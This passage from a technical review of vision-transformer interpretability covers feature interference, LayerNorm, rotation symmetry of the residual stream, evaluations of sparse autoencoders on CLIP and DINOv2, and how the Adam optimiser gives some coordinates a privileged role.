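This kind of overlap can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to store which words occur in passages of internet text. The networks placed words that tend to occur together in related directions, so they strengthened each other's readings, and used a nonlinear function to suppress false positives. In images, for example, suppose the directions for fur and whiskers have a cosine of 0.3. In a photograph of a cat with both at strength 1, each reading is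 1.3. In a photograph of a fur coat, the whiskers reading is 0.3, which a threshold of 0.5 removes.

Real vision models don't seem to use random directions either. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined the feature directions that a sparse autoencoder found in DINOv2. Many formed clusters, and some formed opposite pairs. The directions overlapped more than they would in an arrangement designed to keep them apart. Some features that encode position were active much of the time, so they would add to the interference in many readings. If the clusters reflect the network's own features and not just the autoencoder's, 0.20 is only a baseline, and the true interference will vary considerably between features and between images.

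### Features that persist and features that change

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, followed individual features through the network. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled 6,600 of the features by hand. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to objects and their parts. For a given image, they used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the features of the next layer, and kept the most important features as a "circuit".

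One circuit shows how the supervised ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. The main features in layers 0 to 5 respond to green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears and lasts to the end of the network. Some content therefore stays recognisable over several layers, while other features combine into new ones.

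The appendix to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* checks this by comparing the features' directions. For most pairs of neighbouring layers in the apple circuit, the strongest connections linked the features with the most similar directions, as one would expect if the skip connection had carried them over. In two of the three exceptions, between layers 0 and 1 and between layers 8 and 9, much of the next feature seemed to come from the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In the third, between layers 3 and 4, two features appeared to combine into one. Their cosines with the new feature were 0.44 and 0.48, and their sum had a cosine of 0.62.

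These values are far above chance, since the best of 3,000 random directions would reach only about 0.13. They are weaker evidence that the two features combine, because another single feature in layer 3 had a higher cosine with the new feature (0.68) than the pair did. The main evidence that they combine is the estimated contributions.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the circuits account for the model's output. They kept only each circuit's features, set all others to their median values, and measured how much of the correct class's score remained, averaging over circuits of different sizes.

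| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected single coordinates | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Kim and colleagues removed one misleading feature from the supervised ViT for each of seven ImageNet classes. For example, photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the model partly relied on it. After the removals, the model was better at telling images of the class from images that showed only the misleading feature (average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. Smaller side effects may not show up in the accuracy figure. The circuits average each feature over all tokens and leave out the details of attention, so they can't show which patch supplied the CLS token with a feature.

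*From Edges to Depth* tested the direction in the patch tokens that a linear probe uses to estimate distance from the camera. Removing it at layer 5 raised the probe's average error from 0.88 to 2.29 metres, while removing random directions made no difference. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the distance information is concentrated in that one direction. A linear probe depends on a vector only through its dot product with the probe's direction, so removing that direction makes any linear probe give the same output for every patch. Removing random directions had no effect because they are almost at right angles to the probe's direction. Training a new probe on the edited vectors would show whether other directions hold the same information.

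The same paper's finding that transplanted distance signals fade also has more than one explanation. Later layers may cancel the signal. Or, because the paper used a different probe direction at each layer, the signal may still be in the residual stream while the next layer's probe measures a different direction.

### Why addition does not prevent interference

The figure of 0.20 measures only the overlap between directions. LayerNorm also causes interference between features at right angles, because its scaling depends on the whole vector. If a token contains nine such features, all at strength 1, LayerNorm scales each to 9.2, but with 33 features it scales each to only 4.8. The relative strengths stay the same, but the next layer's nonlinear functions and softmax also respond to absolute size.

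Mixing content is part of an MLP layer's function. If a neuron adds the readings for "green" and "round", subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, it responds only when both are present. Removing "green" also removes the effect of "round" on this neuron, however well separated the two directions are.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt develops this into a general objection to calling the residual stream linear. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ at one layer changes the input to every later layer, so all their outputs change too, in nonlinear ways. The final state is therefore not the old one plus $\mathbf{v}$, or plus some simple function of $\mathbf{v}$. Researchers often call the stream linear because its final state is the sum of what the layers added, and they use this to justify methods such as the logit lens, or steering, in which one adds a vector to the stream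 to change the model's behaviour. Hewitt argues that the sum does not predict what such an addition will do.

A stream with a single coordinate $x$ is enough to show this. Suppose the next layer adds twice the amount by which $x$ exceeds 1, and nothing if $x$ is 1 or less. At $x = 1$, the layer adds nothing and the result is 1. If we raise $x$ to 2, the layer adds 2 and the result is 4, so an edit of +1 becomes a change of +3. If we instead lower $x$ to 0, the layer adds nothing and the result is 0, so an edit of −1 remains a change of −1.

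Hewitt also points out that a network without skip connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its final state is a weighted sum of all layer outputs in which the last output has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. Such a sum therefore gives no information about the effects of an edit. With skip connections, however, every earlier output has weight 1, so it is still part of the final vector unless a later layer has cancelled it.

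Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often works in practice, perhaps because skip connections make it easier for training to find functions that behave this way. But experiments have to show this for each method. The objection does not affect the breakdown of the CLS token into direct contributions, which describes a single run and does not predict the effects of interventions.

### How LayerNorm separates the CLS token from the patches

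LayerNorm also affects how the CLS token and the patches interact. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between the CLS token and the patch tokens before and after each step of a block, averaged over 1,000 images. In a large DINOv2 model, the attention and MLP layers increased this similarity, while the LayerNorm before attention sharply reduced it. After that LayerNorm, the similarity was negative in DINOv2 and in the supervised DeiT-III, and close to zero in versions of DINOv2 with registers or a similar remedy. The similarity among patches fell only slightly and stayed positive.

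All tokens pass through the same LayerNorm, so it can separate them only because they differ in which coordinates are large. For example, ignoring the subtraction of the mean, a CLS token (1, 0, 5) and a patch token (0, 1, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, almost all of it due to the third coordinate. If LayerNorm's gain for that coordinate is 0.1 and the other gains are 1, the tokens become proportional to (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), and their similarity falls to 0.2. In a large DINOv2 model, Marouani and colleagues found a coordinate near the end of the network that was large in patch tokens and almost zero in the CLS token. They also found that the two kinds of token shared fewer of their largest coordinates as depth increased. Such outlier coordinates are evidence against the idea that all coordinates are alike.

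The separation exists only in what the attention layer receives. The residual stream itself keeps the part that the tokens have in common.

Marouani and colleagues suspected that the network uses some of its capacity to tell the CLS token and the patches apart. They trained large DINOv2 models with separate weights for the CLS token and the patches in some layers. The tokens still exchanged information through attention. In the table, "normalising layers" means LayerNorm and a related step that rescales each layer's output, which had separate weights in all blocks. The query, key and value matrices were separate only in the first third.

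| Separate weights for | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mean intersection-over-union) | Depth error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalising layers | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Both | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |

Separate normalising layers account for about half of the gain in segmentation, although they add only 0.05 per cent more parameters. Separate matrices help little without them. With separate normalising layers throughout, also separating all other layers in the first half gave a segmentation score of 65.7, but doing the same in the second half brought the score back to 64.5. The conflict between the two kinds of token therefore seems to lie mainly in the early blocks. The CLS token and the patches have separate residual streams and compete only for shared weights, so this conflict differs from interference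 within a vector.

The same experiments included the CaiT design, which keeps the CLS token out of the early blocks. Trained with DINOv2, it reached 84.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.3 per cent for the standard design. When both models had learned biases in the keys and values of each head, which serve much the same purpose as registers, CaiT reached 85.2 per cent and the standard design 85.4 per cent. This suggests that the CLS token helps the patches in early blocks partly by giving attention a constant default target.

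## The view that features are directions and coordinates are arbitrary

Many interpretability researchers expect the content of a residual stream to lie along directions, and see the 768 coordinates as an arbitrary choice of axes. They hold this view partly because the transformer architecture is mathematically equivalent in any rotated coordinate system, and partly because experiments on vision models often find learned directions easier to interpret than single coordinates. These reasons don't establish what an individual coordinate holds after training.

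### Rotating a network without changing its output

If we rotate the residual-stream vectors of all tokens in a trained vision transformer in the same way and adjust the weights to match, the network gives the same output for every image, although all its residual-stream coordinates have changed. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proved this for transformers whose normalisation only divides a vector by its length, and showed how to convert models with LayerNorm into that form. *GLF-Q* (2026), which compresses vision transformers, applies the same argument to them.

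The conversion is necessary because LayerNorm's gains and offsets act on single coordinates and, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, its mean subtraction singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Some vision transformers, such as DINOv2, also use LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by one learned gain per coordinate. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) writes the attention update of such a model as $\mathbf{z} + \mathrm{LS}(\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z})))$. Neighbouring weights can absorb all of these steps.

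Call a matrix that reads from the stream $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ (the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix) and one that writes to it $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. LayerScale goes first. If its gains are $\lambda$ and the layer's internal result is $\mathbf{h}$, then

$$\lambda\odot(W_{\mathrm{out}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{out}}) = (\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,W_{\mathrm{out}})\,\mathbf{h} + \lambda\odot\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{out}}$$

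so a rescaled matrix and bias do the same job.

Next, we make LayerNorm's mean subtraction unnecessary. The matrix $M = I - \tfrac{1}{768}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. We multiply everything that enters the stream by $M$: the patch embeddings, the position vectors, the starting CLS token, and the output matrices and biases of all layers. Every vector added to the stream then has mean zero, so the stream does too, and LayerNorm has no mean left to subtract. The output stays the same because all layers and the final classifier read the stream through a LayerNorm that would have removed the mean anyway.

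The gains $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$ of LayerNorm go into the matrix that reads next. If $\mathbf{n}$ is the normalised vector,

$$W_{\mathrm{in}}(\gamma\odot\mathbf{n}+\beta)+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}} = (W_{\mathrm{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,\mathbf{n} + (W_{\mathrm{in}}\beta+\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}})$$

The remaining part of LayerNorm is $N(\mathbf{z}) = \sqrt{768}\,\mathbf{z}/\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert$, which is RMSNorm without gains. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^{\top}R = I$. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so $N(R\mathbf{z}) = R\,N(\mathbf{z})$. We now replace the weights as follows.

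| Part of the network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors (patches, positions, CLS token) | $\mathbf{e}$ | $R\mathbf{e}$ |
| Matrices and biases that write to the stream | $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{out}}$ | $RW_{\mathrm{out}}$, $R\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{out}}$ |
| Matrices and biases that read from the stream | $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}$ | $W_{\mathrm{in}}R^{\top}$, $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}$ |
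| Final classifier | $E$ | $ER^{\top}$ |

A layer in the new network receives $R\mathbf{z}$ instead of $\mathbf{z}$ and computes

$$W_{\mathrm{in}}R^{\top}N(R\mathbf{z}) = W_{\mathrm{in}}R^{\top}R\,N(\mathbf{z}) = W_{\mathrm{in}}N(\mathbf{z})$$

This is what the layer computed before. The rotation cancels before any nonlinear function acts, so the attention weights and the MLP neurons keep their old values. The layer writes $RW_{\mathrm{out}}\mathbf{h}$ to the stream, so the stream becomes $R(\mathbf{z}+W_{\mathrm{out}}\mathbf{h})$, the rotated version of the old sum. The same holds for each later layer, and the classifier undoes the rotation at the end.

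In the earlier example, fur at strength 3 and wheels at strength 1 gave the vector (2.83, 1.41). If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the vector becomes (3, −1). The first coordinate is now the strength of fur, and the second is the strength of wheels with the sign reversed. A network with mixed coordinates and one with clean coordinates can therefore compute the same function.

### What the symmetry proves and what it leaves open

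A rotation of 768-dimensional space has 294,528 independent angles, so every trained ViT-Base/16 belongs to a large family of networks that have different coordinates but give the same output for every input. The architecture therefore doesn't require any particular axes.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked that this holds on a real computer, where rounding errors could make some axes better than others. They trained a language model of 200 million parameters with a normalising step that treats all directions alike, then rotated it at random. The rotation changed the test loss, which was about 3.02, by far less than the loss varies between training runs with different random starting points. Models trained with a random rotation between the stream and each layer also learned as well as the ordinary model.

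Even the number of coordinates is partly arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that $R$ can be a rectangular matrix that places the stream inside a wider one. A network with 768 coordinates then becomes one with, say, 1,024 that computes the same function (after a constant rescaling).

The thought experiment about word embeddings allowed any invertible transformation, including one that stretches some directions. A transformer allows less freedom, because its normalising step divides by a vector's length, and stretching changes that length. Doubling the first coordinate of (3, 4) raises its length from 5 to 7.2, but doubling the first coordinate of (0, 5) leaves its length at 5, so no fixed change to the next weights could compensate for both. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the angle between two feature directions is the same in every rotated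 network, even though the coordinates of each direction change.

The argument doesn't show that training ignores the axes. If training put the fur feature on coordinate 12, the rotated copies would have it on a mixture of coordinates, but the original would still have it on coordinate 12. Training also adjusts the original weights, which include a separate gain for each coordinate, rather than the converted ones. Elhage and colleagues found that the coordinates of trained language models do differ from random directions, which they provisionally attribute to the optimiser Adam. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to remove unusually large coordinate values, so that it can store each number in four bits. This rotation would not help if the original axes were no different from random ones.

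### Comparing coordinates with learned features in CLIP

Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find where features lie in a trained model. An SAE takes a residual-stream vector, computes an activation for each feature in a large dictionary, and sets all but the largest activations to zero. It then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each remaining activation by that feature's learned direction and adding the results. Training adjusts the directions to bring the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original.

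In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) compared the features of such dictionaries with what they call the original neurons of CLIP ViT-L. Papers often use "neuron" for a hidden unit of an MLP, but in four of the five places they tested, the "neurons" are the 1,024 coordinates of the CLS token in the residual stream. The fifth place is the output of CLIP's final projection.

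Their MonoSemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a neuron resemble each other. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image model, DINOv2. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the neuron's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value over all images is 0 and its highest is 1. For $N$ images, the paper gives the score as

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n}\sum_{m\neq n}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}$$

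The text describes this as an average weighted by the activations, which would mean dividing by the sum of the weights $\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$ instead of the number of pairs. Only the weighted version fits the published scores. With the printed formula, a feature that responds to a few dozen images among thousands would score close to zero, yet some SAE features score 1.00.

The table compares the coordinates with an SAE that has the same number of features, 1,024.

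| Layer | Coordinates: average | Coordinates: best | SAE features: average | SAE features: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

Since the two have the same width, the improvement can't come just from having more features to choose from. Larger dictionaries had even higher top scores, up to 1.00. Pach and colleagues also showed people two sets of images and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. In 79 per cent of 1,000 questions, the majority chose the set with the higher score.

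Coordinates do much worse than SAE features on this score, but almost any coordinate would get the same result. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so only the images that activate it count. A residual-stream coordinate has a positive or negative value for every image. After rescaling, most images fall near the middle of the range, so all pairs get similar weights and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images.

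Suppose a coordinate has a rescaled value of 1 for 50 photographs of koalas and 0.5 for 49,950 other photographs. Each pair of koala photographs has a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.0135. The coordinate separates the koalas perfectly from the other photographs, but its score exceeds 0.0135 by only about 0.000003 because the koala pairs make up a tiny part of the total weight. An SAE feature active on the same 50 photographs and zero elsewhere would score 0.9.

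The published numbers fit this explanation. The coordinates' scores average 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0003 to 0.0004. Pach and colleagues also measured similarity with a CLIP model, which gives any two photographs a much higher similarity than DINOv2 does. The coordinates' average then rose to 0.48, while the SAE averages for the same model were between 0.52 and 0.63. A random direction in the stream should score about the same as a coordinate. So the comparison shows that SAEs find directions that respond selectively to similar images, but it reveals little about the coordinates. A fairer comparison would count only each coordinate's highest values, and do the same for random directions.

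### Do the learned directions affect the output?

Directions that look meaningful could still have no influence on the model. Pach et al. tested this with LLaVA, a language model that receives its image tokens from CLIP. They fixed one SAE feature at a high value in all the image tokens and asked LLaVA to name the picture's content in one word. They used CLIP to compare that word with the images that activate the feature most. Over 1,000 photographs and ten features, the average similarity rose from 0.211 to 0.263. For comparison, photographs and their correct class names average 0.283, and random pairs average 0.185. Karayalçin et al. likewise found that editing a single residual-stream direction changes the predictions of a vision transformer that classifies images.

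These results support the claim that features are directions in a causal sense. They are also compatible with coordinates having their own effects, since a coordinate is also a direction and nobody in these experiments edited one for comparison. Kim and colleagues did compare SAE features with single coordinates in their residual replacement model, and circuits of features preserved more of the correct class's score than circuits of coordinates.

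### A dictionary of 32,000 features

The dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes the patch and other tokens of DINOv2-Base with registers. It contains 32,000 features for a stream of 768 coordinates. It uses only eight features for each token, yet accounts for more than 88 per cent of the variance.

Some of the features would be hard to guess in advance. For many ImageNet classes, one of the features most useful for classification is active everywhere except on the object, and removing the object from the image turns the feature off. For segmentation, the 50 most useful features all respond to the borders of objects. For estimating depth, the useful features fall into groups that respond to perspective lines, to shadows or to changes in texture.

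The paper also measures how the directions relate to the coordinates, which few SAE studies do. It uses the Hoyer score, which for a direction $\mathbf{d}$ with 768 coordinates is

$$H(\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\sqrt{768} - \lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{768}-1}$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coordinate values and $\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. A direction along a single coordinate scores 1, one that uses all coordinates equally scores 0, and a random direction scores about 0.21. The directions in the dictionary have low scores, so they are spread over many coordinates.

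This is more relevant to the status of coordinates than any monosemanticity score, but the method is biased towards this result. To make the dictionary stable between training runs, the researchers required each direction to be a weighted average of real token vectors. If a network stored each feature in its own coordinate, with no negative values, and each token contained 100 features, every token vector would have 100 nonzero coordinates. Any weighted average of tokens would then have at least 100, so the dictionary could not contain a direction along a single coordinate even though the network stored its features that way. An SAE without this constraint would be a better test.

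*Into the Rabbit Hull* also questions whether features are directions. It proposes that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each made from a few landmark points, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. On this view, a token's closeness to a landmark is what matters, and pushing the token further along the same direction eventually takes it out of the region where real tokens lie. One reason to expect this is that an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which always lies between them. As evidence, the paper reports that straight lines between tokens tend to leave the region that real tokens occupy, and that about ten landmarks per image could rebuild the tokens at least as well as an SAE did. It calls the proposal a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, features are not simply directions, but it gives no special role to coordinates either,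 because rotation does not affect distances or mixtures.

### Vision models need many active features

In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 features on every layer of a CLIP and a DINO model, and found that vision tokens activate far more features than text tokens do. Good SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 use 12 to 74 features per token, while one set of SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 used about 700 to 2,100.

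In most layers, more features were active than the stream has coordinates (768). With that many active at once, readings along random directions would be mostly interference. Joseph and colleagues suggest several explanations for the high number of active features. For instance, images may contain more information per token than text, because this model divides each image into about 50 patches, or the training methods may suit language better than vision.

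Training settings explain part of the difference. These SAEs had only a weak penalty for using many features, and the one layer with a stronger penalty had about half as many active features as the layer before. Joseph and colleagues also trained SAEs on the CLS token alone, allowing exactly 64 active features. The CLS-only SAEs still explained 84 to 96 per cent of the variance, so the CLS token can have a fairly sparse description, though with a larger error.

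In the same SAEs, only 5 per cent of the dictionary was ever active on the CLS token at layer 1, and 64 features explained 96 per cent of the variance. By layer 11, the last layer, 98 per cent of the dictionary was active, and 64 features explained only 84 per cent of the variance. The CLS token evidently differs from image to image in many more ways in late layers than in early ones.

In the late layers, replacing the CLS token with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction slightly lowered the model's loss. At layer 11 the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578, whereas replacing the activations with zeros raised it to 6.9086. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. If so, some of the variance that SAEs fail to explain does not matter to the model, but the fall in loss is only about 3 per cent of the rise caused by zeroing.

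### When one direction dominates the scores

All of these results rely on SAEs to find the features that the network uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that two standard ways of judging an SAE can be badly misleading. Its main experiments are on language models, where a few tokens have enormous values in a few fixed coordinates. These massive activations can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

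An SAE can then get an excellent score by rebuilding PC1 and doing little else. If PC1 accounts for a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the total is

$$U_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,U_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

When PC1 holds 99 per cent of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), an SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses 30 per cent of the remaining variance misses only 0.3 per cent of the total. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

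The second problem is that the features that look most important are less likely than features overall to reappear when an SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and counted a feature as shared if the other SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They measured each feature's importance by how much worse the language model became when they removed it. In five models, only 5 to 11 per cent of the 50 most important features were shared, compared with 47 to 63 per cent of all features. One would expect the opposite, because the features that matter most to the model should be the easiest to find again.

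This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first axis of a plane and the SAE has to rebuild the vector (10, 0). It could use one feature along (1, 0) with activation 10, or two features along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with activation 10, whose sideways parts cancel. Removing one of the two leaves (5, −8.7) or (5, 8.7). The network then receives a large signal at right angles to PC1, so the removed feature looks very important. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the sideways parts can point in any direction at right angles to PC1, and these directions differ between training runs. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the 50 most important features, one at a time, this caused 88 to 100 per cent of the damage in the four models highlighted for this test.

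The main remedy is to subtract the PC1 component from each vector, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back afterwards. In the affected language models, this raised the proportion of shared features among the top 50 from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. It also reduced the error outside PC1, by a third in Qwen and by less than 5 per cent in the other models. Leaving features that point partly along PC1 out of the ranking gave similar results without retraining the SAE. Much of the instability among important features is therefore an avoidable artefact, not a sign that the directions are imaginary. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44 to 68 per cent of features were shared even after subtracting PC1.

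### The confound in DINOv2

The remedy had a much smaller effect in DINOv2. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the patch tokens of DINOv2-Base after layer 8, with 6,144 features and an average of 32 active per token. Patch vectors were up to 57 times as long as the median. All values in the table are percentages. The fourth row shows results after moving the output of 50 neurons to an extra token, following the method Jiang and colleagues used to relocate high-norm vectors.

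| Condition | Variance along PC1 | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Features shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 96.2 | 1.3 | 34.3 | 28.8 |
| PC1 removed before training | 96.2 | 1.3 | 33.3 | 16.6 |
| Random direction removed | 96.2 | 1.3 | 34.4 | 28.5 |
| Register added after training | 4.0 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 13.8 |
| Model trained with registers | 4.0 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 15.9 |

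The score is as clearly distorted here as in language models. The standard SAE appears to miss only 1.3 per cent of the variance, but it misses about a third of the variance outside PC1. With registers, the patches no longer contain the huge values, so the two figures are nearly equal. The overall figure then rises to more than 40 per cent, which more accurately reflects how much of the patch content the SAE misses.

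Removing PC1 first lowered the error outside it by only one percentage point, and the proportion of shared features fell from 28.8 to 16.6 per cent. This doesn't directly contradict the language results, which concern the 50 most important features, because Delisle and Tan compared only the whole dictionary in DINOv2. Part of the sharing in the standard SAE may have come from features that pointed largely along PC1 and therefore resembled each other. The median similarity between each feature and its best match in another run rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42. But even with PC1 removed, more than four-fifths of the features did not recur in another run, so it would be rash to treat an individual feature from one such SAE as a fixed part of the network. The experiment used only 512 training images, and SAEs trained on more data might agree better.

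The experiment also left out the CLS token, so it doesn't show how much the problem affects the SAEs that Pach and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues trained on CLS tokens. The first problem doesn't affect the MonoSemanticity score, which doesn't depend on explained variance. The dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* comes from a model with registers, which should protect the patch tokens. But it was trained on 261 tokens per image, including the four registers. If the registers' vectors were much longer than the others, the 88 per cent figure could still be too favourable.

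### What SAEs can reveal about coordinates

Good SAE scores support the claim that features lie along directions, but they are no evidence that the axes are arbitrary, because even a perfect SAE would score the same whether or not the coordinates are informative. One network could hold a single feature in each coordinate, while a rotated copy of it mixes many features in every coordinate. If we rotate the SAE's directions along with the stream, each feature has the same activation on every image, and the reconstructed vectors are just as accurate. The best possible dictionary for the copy is therefore the rotated dictionary of the first network, with the same explained variance, number of active features and MonoSemanticity scores.

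That requires comparing the directions with the axes, as the Hoyer score does, or comparing the coordinates with random directions. The low Hoyer scores in DINOv2 are evidence against the idea that each coordinate is reserved for one feature, but weaker evidence than they seem, given how the dictionary was built.

A feature's direction can cut across all the axes while each coordinate still carries a little evidence about the feature. If the direction is spread evenly across the coordinates, a feature of strength 1 shifts each one by only about 0.036 up or down. That shift is hard to notice in a single coordinate, but the dot product that reads the feature combines the contributions from hundreds of coordinates into a clear signal.

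## The view that a few coordinates are special

A transformer can compute the same function along any set of axes, but training may still favour the axes in which the weights are stored. On this view, the preference shows mainly in a few coordinates that take unusually large values, and the others may be no more meaningful than random directions. Most of the evidence on what causes this preference comes from language models.

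### A test for favoured axes

In large language models, a few residual-stream coordinates can have values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues asked why these values are concentrated in particular coordinates. A feature along a random direction adds only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its strength to each of the $d$ coordinates. In their 1,280-coordinate language model, a feature of strength 100 would typically add 2.8 to each. Even large features in random directions should therefore be spread across many coordinates, yet in a typical layer 20 to 60 coordinates produced extreme values.

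To measure this without choosing a threshold, they used kurtosis, which shows how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values. For one token with coordinates $z_i$ and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a normal distribution. If every feature has a random direction, the token is a sum of such vectors, so its coordinates should also look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. In the trained model the kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it to almost exactly 3.

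A kurtosis above 3 is good evidence of a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. If each coordinate held its own feature and the feature strengths were normally distributed, the kurtosis would also be 3.

High kurtosis also provides little information about most of the coordinates, because a single coordinate can produce it while the others show no preference for the axes. Suppose 767 coordinates come from a standard normal distribution and one has the value 10. The kurtosis is then about 12.5. If that value is 100 instead, the kurtosis is about 660.

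### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

Elhage and colleagues found that the outliers remained, and were if anything more extreme, in a model whose normalising step neither subtracts the mean nor has a separate gain for each coordinate. LayerNorm does both, which had made it an obvious possible cause of the outliers.

Another suggestion was that computers store numbers with limited precision, so keeping large and small features in different coordinates might help. The rotation experiments described earlier are evidence against this. There is also a clue to the cause of the heavy tails in the two models trained with built-in rotations. In one, all layers shared a set of axes, which a fixed rotation separated from the residual stream's axes. Kurtosis was about 3 along the stream's axes, but the same vectors had heavy tails along the layers' axes. In the other, each layer had its own rotation,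 and the tails almost disappeared.

The outliers thus seem to arise when many layers store their weights along the same axes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted those weights, because it treats each one separately.

### Why Adam breaks the symmetry

Plain gradient descent changes the weights $\mathbf{w}$ by a small multiple $\eta$ of the gradient $\mathbf{g}$, the vector that shows how the loss depends on each weight. If we rotate the weights of a rotation-symmetric network, the gradient rotates with them:

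$$R\mathbf{w} - \eta R\mathbf{g} = R(\mathbf{w}-\eta\mathbf{g})$$

The rotated network therefore remains a rotated copy of the original after every step. Momentum, which adds up past gradients, doesn't change this. If the random starting weights are also drawn without a bias toward any axis, nothing in training makes one axis special.

Adam also divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large its gradient usually is. In the first step, this turns every gradient value into +1 or −1. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam moves along (1, −1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), a different direction from (1, 1). Plain gradient descent would have moved along (3, 1) in both cases.

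This explains how training can distinguish the axes from other directions. It doesn't explain why a few coordinates become so large.

### Changing the optimiser

In a replication on a language model with only 12 million parameters, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value of 3 with Adam, but stayed at about 3 throughout training with gradient descent and momentum. Gradient descent with momentum took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

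Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, kept Adam's speed but removed its preference for the stored axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. They also tested a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one, so a head with nothing to collect can give every token little weight. The table shows language models with 130 million parameters and a single normalising gain shared by all coordinates. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

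| Optimiser | Softmax | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | ordinary | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Adam | modified | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
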